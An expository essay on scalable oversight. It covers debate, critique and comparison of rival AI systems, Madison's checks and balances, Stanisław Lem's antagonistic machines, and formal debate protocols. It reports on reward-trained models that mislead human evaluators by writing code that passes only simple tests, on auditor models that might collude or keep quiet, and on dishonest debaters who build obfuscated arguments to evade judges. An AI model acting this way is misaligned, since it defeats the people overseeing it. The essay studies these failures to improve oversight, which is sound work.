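# Controlling AI systems by setting competing machines against one another

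## What does it mean to set AI systems against one another?

Setting AI systems against one another is a proposed way of supervising machines whose work people cannot check unaided. The supervisors give one system a task, give a rival system a reason to find fault with the result, and consider the rival's objections when judging the result. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem described such "antagonistic machines" in the 1960s. AI researchers later arrived at similar designs, which they class as *scalable oversight*, a term for any method of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not do, or fully check, alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

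### Work the supervisor cannot do

Suppose a city water utility asks an AI system how to lose less water through leaks. The system proposes lowering the pressure in the mains every night, when few people draw water, and supplies a schedule for four hundred valves and a supporting hydraulic calculation. The manager who has to approve the plan can read it but cannot redo the calculation. Suppose also that the pressure in one hilly district would drop so far that dirty groundwater could seep in through the cracks that now let clean water out. The manager could not tell this plan from a sound one by reading it, and she might discover the problem only after people had drunk the water.

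Her job would be easier if the system had less knowledge of hydraulics than she has. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes this comparison and treats overseeing systems less smart than humans as fairly tractable. That is probably right when she reviews one plan at a time, but less clearly right when she reviews sixty a day. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of machine output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds what an expert could understand. They point to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also cite an OpenAI researcher who says that he and his colleagues have no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read what the first one produced.

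Checkers also mistakenly reject good work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, each of which a specialist had already solved. They initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong. When they checked with the specialists, they found that the machine had been right in every one of these cases and that the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors. GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Unlike these markers, the water manager has no answer key and can't consult anyone who wrote one.

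### Models, rewards and judges

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model is a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the algorithm adjusts them whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. The developers end up with an enormous list of numbers that works. They can see the model's inputs and outputs, but for the most part they cannot tell why one led to the other, and in that sense the model is a black box.

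Training by reward comes after this first stage. The model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The "reward" is only that score, which may come from people's preferences or, where one exists, from an automatic test, such as whether a program runs correctly. Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually train another model to imitate the raters and do most of the scoring.

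But this procedure strengthens whatever the scorer approves of, which may not be correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the difference using two models of about seven billion weights each, very weak by present standards. One answered questions about long texts and the other wrote programs. People judged the output from before and after reward training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After the training, they approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although correctness had barely improved. On the question-answering task, under one version of the reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

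In the programming task, Wen and colleagues had noticed that their human evaluators tended to try a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest. The trained model wrote partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators thought up, and it wrote them in a less readable style. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by cheating instead of doing what was wanted. Evaluators with a whole afternoon for each program would presumably have done better, but people use the model because they don't have that much time.

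In this field, a *judge* is the person or weaker model that decides which machine to believe. The verdict can serve as the reward during training or settle a practical matter, such as whether the valve schedule goes ahead. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, points out that when machines argue in front of a judge, the judge assesses the arguments and not the underlying task. The usefulness of this approach therefore depends on whether arguments about a hydraulic calculation are easier to assess than the calculation itself.

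### Three arrangements

In a **debate**, two models argue before the judge. At the utility, one model defends the night schedule and a second attacks it. The attacker claims that pressure in the hill district falls too low at three in the morning. The defender answers that a booster pump makes up the loss, and the attacker replies that the pump is rated for only half the flow needed. The manager can look up the pump's rating, even though she still cannot recompute four hundred valves. Training rewards the model that persuades the judge, so each side gains by exposing flaws in the other's argument. Bowman and colleagues note that prompting a model to play both parts only approximates the procedure, since the full version needs training that makes the two sides real adversaries. They also note that the side defending a wrong answer is under pressure to produce the most compelling misleading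 evidence it can. Debate is still mainly a research method. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable-oversight protocol of this kind in production.

**Inspection** is simpler. One model writes the plan, and another, the critic, gives the manager a list of its faults. No model defends the plan, so she has to judge for herself which faults are real. The critic may well be the weaker model, because people tend to trust the older, better-understood one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how a difference in strength affects oversight, using Elo ratings, the scale on which chess players are ranked. In chess, a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player scores about ten points out of every eleven. They considered chains of oversight in which a trusted model vets a stronger one, which then becomes the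 trusted model for the next step. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that such a chain succeeds 51.7% of the time when the contest is a debate and 10.0% of the time when the overseer has to find a backdoor hidden in code. The rates fall further as the overseen systems get stronger. These results come from a mathematical model fitted to games, so the direction matters more than the exact figures.

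The third arrangement is **comparison**. Several models do the same job separately, and someone compares the results. The utility might ask five models for the lowest night-time pressure in the hill district. If four give nearly the same figure and the fifth gives one a third as high, the manager knows where to send an engineer with a gauge, but not which figure is right. For this to work, the models need to make different mistakes, but they don't need to be hostile to one another.

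Different AI systems do, to some extent, catch different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI systems look for them. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, while all of them pooled caught 93. Pooling would also add up the systems' false alarms, but Litvak did not count these, so we don't know how many came with the extra catches. The seven errors that every system missed were all pieces of information Litvak had deleted, not mistakes he had inserted. The equivalent at the utility would be a plan that never mentions the hospital at the top of the hill.

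### Madison's design

The idea that rivals can guard one another is much older than computers. Its best-known political statement is James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed United States constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) Madison asks how to keep the branches of a government within their limits when writing the limits down has proved inadequate. He answers that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition": the offices should be arranged so that each official's self-interest leads him to resist the others, rather than relying on finding better officials.

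Madison's argument rests on several assumptions. The first is that the departments of government have separate interests. Each must have "a will of its own", and Madison wants its members to have as little say as possible in appointing or paying the members of the others. He would ideally have the people choose all of them through channels that do not communicate with one another, though he makes an exception for judges, who need special qualifications. The second assumption is that the departments have separate powers. An official who resents an encroachment also needs the "constitutional means" to stop it. Madison worries that these means will be unequal because the legislature predominates in a republic, so he would divide the legislature.

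Madison also assumes that someone with authority over the whole arrangement can act on a complaint. He calls dependence on the people the "primary" control on government and counts rivalry between departments among the "auxiliary precautions". Readers who borrow his line about ambition tend to leave this part out. He also considers a guardian independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, but calls it a precarious security because such a power may side with the oppressors or turn on everyone. The same objection would apply to a single machine set over all the others.

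Several recent designs for AI borrow from this tradition. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies Madison's ideas to the division of power among AI systems, people, states and enterprises. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes that in large populations of AI agents, the agents make the working rules, software carries them out and humans adjudicate. If the human adjudicators don't respond to a warning, an automatic mechanism freezes the suspect activity.

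Holden Karnofsky, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), applied the idea to supervising the models themselves, under the name "AI checks and balances". He starts from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no references to go on and some frauds among the applicants. Karnofsky hopes the child could have the applicants criticise one another and would then only need to verify simple facts. In the machine version, training rewards take the place of Madison's "personal motives". Developers reward one model for giving answers that people rate highly, and reward the model auditing it for showing convincingly that a highly rated answer is misleading.

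*Response to Holden's alignment plan* objects that such tools are too similar to what people have already tried in building human institutions, few of which have reduced the risk of human extinction. The objection is strong against anyone who expects checks and balances to be enough for the very largest dangers, but weaker in the case of the water utility, because audits and second opinions do catch ordinary bad plans.

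### Three conditions

What Madison could assume about officials, the designers of rival machines have to bring about. That gives three conditions.

**The machines must not join forces.** Senators already have careers, reputations and a dislike of being overruled when a constitution is drafted, whereas a model's motives come from training, which may give it aims that its developers did not intend. Karnofsky says an auditing model might best serve such aims by keeping quiet about the worst problems it finds. He suggests using many models that differ enough to make coordination difficult, much as Madison counted on a large republic with many factions to make an unjust majority improbable. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) splits proposing, deciding and authorising among separate components, and states that this separation is useful only if the components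 cannot combine to get round the policies.

**They must not fail together.** This requirement is easy to overlook because Madison and Karnofsky worry mostly about bad intentions, but two machines with no bad intentions can rely on the same outdated map of the pipes. Madison's rule about appointments still applies, since models that learned from much the same text by much the same methods have, in effect, been appointed through a single channel. The seven omissions in Litvak's test are an example of a shared blind spot. A manager who saw all her models approve the plan would have had no reason to look further.

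**People must be able to use the disagreement.** Karnofsky's second worry is that a dispute between two machines could quickly become too hard for humans to referee, as when one adult tells the eight-year-old that another adult is lying and the other denies it. Even when people notice a fault, they may not change their own judgment. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with an AI judge that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in the judge's output and had experts review it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct output. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the machine was wrong, compared with 17% of the cases where it was right.

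## What did Stanisław Lem propose, and why did he doubt it?

Stanisław Lem suggested setting machines against one another in *Summa Technologiae*, a non-fiction treatise on the future of technology first published in Polish in 1964 and in Joanna Zylinska's English translation in 2013. Lem (1921–2006) trained in medicine and made his name with science fiction, above all the novel *Solaris*. In the treatise, he asks how people could control machines whose results they cannot understand. Perhaps, he suggests, they should build "antagonistic" machines that would control the outcomes of one another's actions. In the next sentence, he asks what people should do if the machines' results contradict each other. He spends the following pages on that contradiction and never works out the design.

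Lem makes the suggestion at the end of a long chapter on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018), a study of Lem's technological thought, traces the discipline to wartime seminars where engineers and physiologists noticed that the same mathematics of feedback described calculating machines and nervous systems. This is why Lem moves freely between brains, steel mills and national economies, all of which he sees as regulators, systems that hold certain quantities steady while their surroundings change.

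### A machine cleverer than its builder

The chapter's argument starts from the *intelligence amplifier*, an idea of the English cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A crane multiplies its operator's strength, and Ashby wanted a machine that would do the same for the mind. Lem estimates that a machine that multiplied intelligence as much as industrial machines multiply strength would have an IQ of 10,000. The figure is rhetorical, since IQ scores only rank people against one another. But an engineer who draws up a complete plan for such a machine limits it to what he could think of himself.

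So Lem proposes to do without the plan. Experimenters had fed powdered iron to ciliates, a type of single-celled organism, and then steered them around an aquarium with a magnetic field. The field was the input and the ciliates' movement was the output, and nobody needed to know how a ciliate works. Similarly, when a man jumps over a ditch, his brain solves a hard problem in mechanics, though he could not write down any of the solution. Lem wants the amplifier to work the same way, turning inputs into good outputs without anyone, including its builder, knowing how.

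That makes it a black box. No single person understands every device in use today, but society as a whole does, because somebody understands each one. Lem thinks nobody would understand a large enough black box. He adds that such a system does not follow a repeatable recipe, so it may behave differently when the same situation recurs. He also holds that only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system, so anyone who wants a machine to run an economy will have to accept one they do not understand.

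Lem says Ashby's machine could only select among the options it was given. It could consider many more of them than a person could, but it would not generate new ones. This makes it poorly suited to science, and Lem imagines a different "gnostic" machine for producing theories. Ashby's machine might be very good at management, though, and Lem considers machines that govern the most likely form the amplifier will take.

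### From the steel mill to the ruling machine

Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of cybernetics in industry, had already designed a manager of this kind on paper. The "brain" of his steel mill would respond to any disturbance in the supply of coal and labour or in the market for steel by reorganising the mill until it was back in balance. Beer modelled it on a living organism, and some experts complained that the model lacked "religion", because an organism's only criterion of value is its own survival. Lem takes the complaint further by asking whether the mill may devour its competitors. He also asks whether it should turn itself into a plastics factory if the world stops needing steel, and why it should choose plastics.

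Beer's answer was to put a board of owners above the brain to make the general decisions. Lem replies that the brain would still be making moral decisions whenever it laid off workers or cut their pay to improve efficiency. He then imagines several such mills, built by different designers for different firms, competing to survive. A mill that needs its human manager's approval before every morally loaded step no longer regulates itself. But without that requirement, one mill may wreck the national economy merely by doing its task so well that it bankrupts all the others.

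Rules offer only limited protection. Lem points out that programming a mill to protect its workers makes it a different machine and a less efficient producer. Labour laws that apply to every mill would limit the harm to workers, but might shift it to rival companies or foreign steelmakers. The machine also cannot alert anyone to the harm, because nothing in it detects when it is doing harm or to whom.

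The mills are already machines set against one another, and the results are bad. But nobody has arranged their competition so that one mill gains by exposing what another does wrong. The obvious remedy is a higher regulator that imposes labour law, fair competition and full employment on all of them. Lem puts such a regulator "on the throne of economic power" and works through an example.

The regulator forecasts that population growth will soon lower the standard of living. It also receives data about a harmless chemical that makes women fertile on fewer days of the year, and it decides to add the chemical to the drinking water. The plan works only if it is kept secret, since people would otherwise drink from wells and rivers. Lem supposes that the designers have foreseen such plans, so the regulator has to publish all the changes it intends to make, and a human advisory body can block any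 of them. The advisers veto the chemical.

The forecast has not changed, however, so the regulator keeps searching for something that lowers the birth rate. Suppose a medicine against tooth decay causes a genetic mutation that is harmless by itself but reduces fertility when combined with a second mutation caused by a popular baldness remedy. The regulator has no information about genes, but it detects a correlation between the tooth medicine and a falling birth rate and reports it. The advisers order experiments on animals, which show no effect on fertility because the animals have not been given the baldness remedy. The advisers then approve the medicine.

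The machine in this story discloses everything it has, and the advisers act as careful people would. The disclosure rule still fails because the machine does not have the dangerous fact. Lem insists that his regulator is just a device that looks for statistical connections and uses the ones that work, not an "electronic Satan". After a hundred years, he says, prosperity might turn out to have left every sixth child with a short tail. The advisers' veto is also hard to use well, because most of the time they cannot tell whether to apply it, and using it too often would leave no regulation.

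The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski called Lem an outstanding ideologue of technocracy in a 1964 review of the book. Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, finds the label short-sighted, and he is clearly right about this passage. Lem concludes that handing a whole society to a machine is possible but undesirable. He would use black boxes to model social processes and to solve particular economic and administrative tasks, and leave the decisions to people. Majewski finds it hard to read the passage without thinking of the centrally planned economy, though he doubts that Lem intended the comparison.

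### Why honest machines disagree

Leaving the decisions to people is only useful if they can understand what the machines tell them. Lem doubts that they always could. Pupils understand Euclid's geometry although they would never have discovered it, but he rejects this as a reason to think people will always understand what cleverer machines find. The teacher did not invent geometry either, and he explains it in a language the pupils already half know. A machine's theory of society might be a system of equations in an unfamiliar notation, with too many terms for anyone to hold in memory. The machine could simplify it, but each simplification would leave something out. Lem compares this to the fairy tale in which a sage brings a curious king a library on a string of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, and the king still finds them too complicated.

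Lem considers using antagonistic machines to control what people cannot understand. If two machines produce conflicting theories, the theories are useless, but people can put them aside. When machines manage production, energy or research, however, somebody has to act on what they recommend.

Lem imagines these machines in tiers. Local coordinators come into conflict over investment or energy, so there are national and continental ones above them, and finally a Planetary Coordinator with a board of human advisers. The problems are too complex for the board to judge unaided, so it has its own machines, which check the continental machines by repeating their work. He says the two sets of machines could certainly give different results, even if all of them work properly. In his account, bias comes from the weights a machine attaches to conflicting considerations, not from emotion.

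Two machines can start from the same facts and still reach opposite conclusions if they assign different values to a single harm. Suppose both calculate that a new dam would save a region 100 million a year and force 5,000 people to move. One counts each forced move as a cost of 15,000 a year, and the other counts it as 25,000. The first machine therefore calculates a net benefit of 25 million a year, and the second a net loss of the same amount. Neither has miscalculated. To prevent such disagreements, the designers would have to set in advance the right price for every possible conflict of interests, and Lem says that no such price list can exist.

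Chance also makes the machines' results differ, because they are probabilistic systems and no two work identically. With so many variables, they cannot calculate an exact solution, so they approach one by successive approximations and become somewhat biased along the way. Lem explains this using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The machine is a player facing a coalition of producers, traders, carriers and so on, and it tries to keep a balance that benefits everyone or at least does the least damage. Several machines starting from the same position will play different games, just as several people would if they took turns playing chess against the same opponent. The more complex the problem, the more their results can differ.

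Adding another machine does not solve the board's problem. If its answer matches one side's, the board has to trust its weights over the others', and checking those weights would require yet another machine. Meanwhile, the board still has to decide whether to build the dam. Lem says only that an infinite regress is impossible and that "something has to be done".

In Lem's account, the human controller does very little. He carries the tape with the results from one machine to the other while they agree, but when they disagree he can only toss a coin, so the supreme coordinator has become "a random mechanism of selection".

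### A ban, and a power failure

Lem drafts a decree against any coordinating machine so powerful that its human controller can no longer assess its results, but immediately dismisses it as "pure fiction". He argues that as the economy becomes more complicated, it will need more coordination, and people will exceed this limit because they have to. To the objection that we manage without such machines today, he replies that our society is still simple. A medieval city needed only food and water, but a modern city without electricity becomes a nightmare, as Manhattan did "a few years ago" when the lifts and subway trains stopped.

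This part of the argument is less developed than the rest, because Lem asserts that the pressure will be irresistible without saying who exerts it. His example of the steel mills suggests an answer, although he does not make the connection himself. The mill with scruples produces less efficiently than the one without, and a country that kept its machines simple enough to check might similarly fall behind its neighbours. That would make the ban hard for one country to keep alone, but not impossible for all countries to keep together.

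The power failure also helps date the passage, which Lem may not have written in 1964. Leś notes that Lem revised the book from edition to edition, and Zylinska translated the 1974 text. The black boxes must have been in the first edition, since Wacław Mejbaum attacked them in a 1965 discussion of the book. But the section on the antagonistic machines is at least partly later. It describes an experiment on chess players' eye movements from a 1966 issue of a Russian journal, and the book's conclusion is dated August 1966. This suggests that Lem added the later material for the second edition, *Summa technologiae* (1967), which a library catalogue lists as expanded. That edition has 579 pages, while Majewski gives 470 for the first.

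Lem does not say which power failure he means. The obvious candidate is the blackout of November 1965, but nobody in August 1966 would have described that as a few years back, so the sentence would have to come from the 1974 revision. If he meant an earlier failure, the sentence could have been in any edition. None of this shows whether the antagonistic machines were in the 1964 text, so they can only be safely dated to between 1964 and 1974.

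### The dilemma, step by step

Lem compresses his reasoning into a few sentences. Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A coordinating machine either can take account of more variables than a person can, or it cannot.
2. If it cannot, there is no point in building it.
3. If it can, a person cannot work out the right decision independently of the machines.
4. Two such machines, both in good order, will sometimes give different answers to the same problem.
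5. A further machine only adds an answer that the person cannot check either.
6. A person who cannot work out the right decision has no good reason to prefer one machine's answer to another's.

It follows that whenever the machines are worth having and they disagree, the person in charge can do no better than toss a coin.

The second premise is too strong. A machine that considers no more than a person does may still be worth building because it is faster or cheaper, and Lem expects machines to do plenty of laborious counting and fetching for us. But he isn't worried about those machines, so his argument still holds for the ones he is worried about.

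The sixth premise matters more, but Lem never states it. He moves straight from claiming that a person cannot "find his way" among the results to claiming that the person cannot choose between them.

### Does choosing require solving?

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, and where that is so, the sixth premise is false. Suppose two machines each offer a pair of factors for a very large number. Someone who could never have found either pair can multiply them out and discard the pair that gives the wrong product.

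Lem's remarks about the pupils and the king make it plausible that people will be unable to follow a machine's theory as a whole. They don't answer this point, because a person choosing between two results may need to follow only the part where they differ. If one plan for the dam assumes a wet decade and the other a dry one, the board can ask a hydrologist about rainfall without studying the rest of the economy.

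Oddly, Lem calls the machines antagonistic, but in his example they do not attack each other's work. The controller receives only their finished results and can only compare them. A debate or an inspection would give him a particular objection to look into, which is a much smaller task than assessing a planetary economy.

One of Lem's own observations could support a reply. He notes that a physicist can study the atom and ignore the planets, whereas in a society the decisive factor may be one person at one moment and a mass of people the next. If everything affects everything else, two plans may differ slightly in ten thousand places, with no single difference large enough to decide between them. There would then be no one disputed claim, like the rainfall forecast, to send to the hydrologist. Lem had no way to find out how often real disagreements are like this.

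His own explanations of why machines disagree also weaken the case for tossing a coin. One explanation is that the machines use different weights. In the dam example, no machine has miscalculated, so a search for an error will find nothing. But the board does not need to redo the calculation, only to learn that the machines differ over how bad it is to make someone leave home. People are entitled to an opinion on that question and probably already have one. The sixth premise therefore fails here too, if somebody can extract the weights from the machines. With a black box this may not be possible, and some of the weights may apply to quantities that have no name in any human language.

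Two strong chess players can beat the same opponent with quite different moves. If the machines differ only in this way, both plans are good and the board loses little by tossing a coin to choose between them. The toss is dangerous only if one of the plans is bad, and Lem's account of why sound machines disagree doesn't imply that one is. The reason for fear comes from his earlier story about the tooth medicine, in which a plan looked harmless to everybody but was not. There, a second regulator that warned against the medicine, even if it couldn't explain why, would have given the advisers a reason to look again.

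Lem's argument holds when the machines cannot identify what they disagree about, or when the disagreement affects the whole calculation, as could well happen in planning a planetary economy. It does not show that people can never choose between machines that outperform them. A board that chose between good plans by tossing a coin would get a good plan, but this would still be objectionable because the board would not be governing.

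### The adviser that never commands

Lem considers this loss of authority at the end of the chapter. He describes a regulator that has no power and only gives advice, and people can keep the final decision forever. But whenever they decide against the advice, they find that the machine's alternative would have served them better, because the machine took more into account. After several painful lessons, he says, humanity could turn into "a well-behaved child", always ready to listen.

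In Lem's account, the regulators have no egoism or desire for power, and people who saw these in them would be inventing a mythology. The regulators begin by watching a few processes and gradually take in nearly all of social life, because at each step they do the work better. Lem alludes to the Cyclops Polyphemus, who got no help from his neighbours because he cried out that "No One", the name Odysseus had given him, was attacking. Here, too, "No One" is moving against us, though this time for our own good. Lem grants that an adviser is weaker than a ruler, and asks whether its weakness becomes our strength.

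The painful lessons are hard to reconcile with the coin. If people learn that the machine was right, they must be able to judge its advice by the results, at least afterwards, and a record of results would also give them a reason to trust one machine over another. Lem does not notice that this gives his controller a tool, though not a very reliable one. A government that rejects the dam never sees the country in which the dam was built, so it has to rely on someone else's account of what it missed, which may well be the machine's. Some results also take much longer to appear than others. People would learn to obey from advice that proved right within a year or two, and would then go on obeying advice about things like the tooth medicine, whose effects take a century to appear.

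## Why might rival machines help a judge who knows less than they do?

Lem's controller tosses a coin because he cannot work out which machine is right. There are two theoretical arguments that he may not need the coin. In the first, the machines attack each other's answers until their dispute narrows to a point small enough for him to check. In the second, he consults several advisers with different biases, and each has a reason to reveal what another would hide. Both arguments have proofs, but these depend on substantial assumptions about the machines and the person.

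### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems on a game. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent gains exactly what the other loses. The paper considers rewarding both agents for honesty instead, but rejects this because nobody can define honesty for the machines in advance, so the two agents could settle on statements that are consistent with each other but false.

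The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent does best to open with the right answer, because its opponent could defeat any other answer.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that his passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither of them goes through the beaches, the prices and the weather. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Friends planning a trip ought to change their minds as they talk, but the agents are supposed to have considered every option before the debate starts. The debate only has to show where the weaker answer fails.

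### One line of play out of 590 trillion

Suppose a board game lasts ten turns, and the player to move always has 30 possible moves. The game can go in 30¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, ways. Someone who read one every second would need about 19 million years to read them all. Suppose Alice claims that the first player can force a win. Her claim depends on all the possible games, but a judge who knows only the rules can settle it by watching a single game, provided that both players are perfect.

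Once the last move has been made, anyone can see who won. One turn earlier, the player to move is winning if at least one of her 30 moves leads to a win for her, and is losing otherwise. The same rule can be applied one turn at a time to label every position back to the opening. If the opening position is a win for Alice, she has a move at each of her turns that keeps it a win, whatever Bob does. If it is a loss for her, Bob has moves that keep it a loss. Either way, the game they actually play ends with the result already set by the opening position, so the judge learns that result without seeing the other 590 trillion games.

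Alice could instead write down her whole strategy, with a reply to every move Bob might make. Bob moves in five of the ten turns, so the strategy would cover 30⁵, or 24.3 million, games. That is far fewer than 590 trillion, but still too many for the judge to read. The judge doesn't have to read them all, because Bob steers the game towards the place where he thinks the strategy fails.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems come in the form of a two-player game. Irving and colleagues convert some of the others by repeated halving, using the counting of prime numbers as an example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and she claims 15 in the lower and 11 in the upper. The upper half contains only 10, so Bob challenges that figure. She splits the 11 into 6 and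 5, he challenges the 5, and after a few more rounds she is committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and awards the debate to Bob.

Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, but a false total would still require a false count for at least one half. The judge only has to do some addition and check one number. Reaching that number takes at most seven halvings for a hundred numbers and thirty for a billion.

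This partly answers the worry that two of Lem's plans might differ slightly in ten thousand places. If the differences just add up, halving the set fourteen times is enough to isolate one. Irving and colleagues are less confident about evidence that combines in more complicated ways, as the effects of an economic plan usually do.

### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the judge with a procedure, H, that answers yes-or-no questions in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a machine can give H evidence to check, such as the factors of a large number, H can also answer those in the class NP.

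Adding an opponent lets the judge settle harder questions. If Alice and Bob make one statement each, Alice wins if there is some statement x such that the judge H still answers yes whatever reply y Bob makes. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a quick judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of turns, and running a simulation for an exponential number of steps, as long as the simulation involves no chance.

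"Optimal play" means that both agents find the best available statement at every turn. In the proof, they have unlimited computing power and H makes no mistakes. Training would also have to produce agents that play this way, which the theorem does not guarantee. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could fail. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them then starts lying and wins for a while.

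They call the theorem an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that such problems are the relevant ones. They think an AI system's advantage over people is likely to come more from facts it has learned about the world than from raw computation. That seems right for most of the work people now give to such systems, and it makes the theorem less reassuring. A debate can go through an argument one step at a time, but much of what a system has learned from data may not take the form of steps.

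### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob knew which half was false, but debaters don't always know where an argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose conclusion both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say which step was at fault. They call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

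The number RSA-2048 illustrates how a dishonest debater can avoid being caught. It has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime but do not reveal its factors. To defend the claim that it has no factors, the debater picks a number X and says there are none below X and none above it. Her honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number by repeating the process, but that is too hard for either of them, so he has to guess. She splits the range he picks in two, he guesses again, and they almost certainly end on a small range that contains no factors.

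Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest proof is visibly simpler than the list of ranges and the judge could take that into account. They worried more about the physics arguments, which looked just like honest ones. To construct such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for it, then does the same with another. If her answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. In that case, she almost certainly has some false premises to build on, but neither she nor her opponent knows which they are.

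If the honest debater can't find the flaw in a long argument, the judge will struggle to find it too. When one step in a thousand is false, checking a single step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and the judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance. The debaters' behavior doesn't help either, because a dishonest debater can also say that a sound argument must contain a mistake he can't find.

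Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything supported by an argument humans could understand, however large. They gave up that hope and concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert who has seen hundreds of similar cases may be right to feel 90% sure of something but be unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check.

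Researchers did find remedies for some other tricks, including *cross-examination*, which stops a debater from changing what an ambiguous statement meant. The organisers save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy can't adapt its answer to the later debate because it has no record of it.

### Writing the whole argument out

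*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate in which the honest side does not need unlimited computing power. In the simplest version of the protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs computation of the order of T log T, only a little more than the task itself takes, even if the liar's computing power is unlimited. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. An obfuscated argument fails here because a person could judge each step, and an honest Bob has enough computing power to check them all.

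People disagree about many such steps, so the main theorem uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine improves students' learning. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its method. Bob objects, so raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

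Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long review, so the proof limits their effect using a number K. If every probability moves by at most one percentage point, the final answer's probability may move by at most about K points. The number of human judgements needed depends on K squared, not on the length of the review. Still, with the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the judge would have to give about 20 million ratings to settle one objection. Proofs of this kind often use larger constants than necessary, and a practical version would presumably accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for far fewer ratings.

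Producing the written argument is the larger burden. For a legal contract, Alice would have to justify every passage in terms a person could follow. A model that reached its answer by a shortcut may be unable to do this, because the version without the shortcut is too long to produce. Halving was supposed to make that version unnecessary.

### Making the prover find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into smaller ones. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the procedure on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if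 she has the direction right, and loses in proportion to it if she has it wrong.

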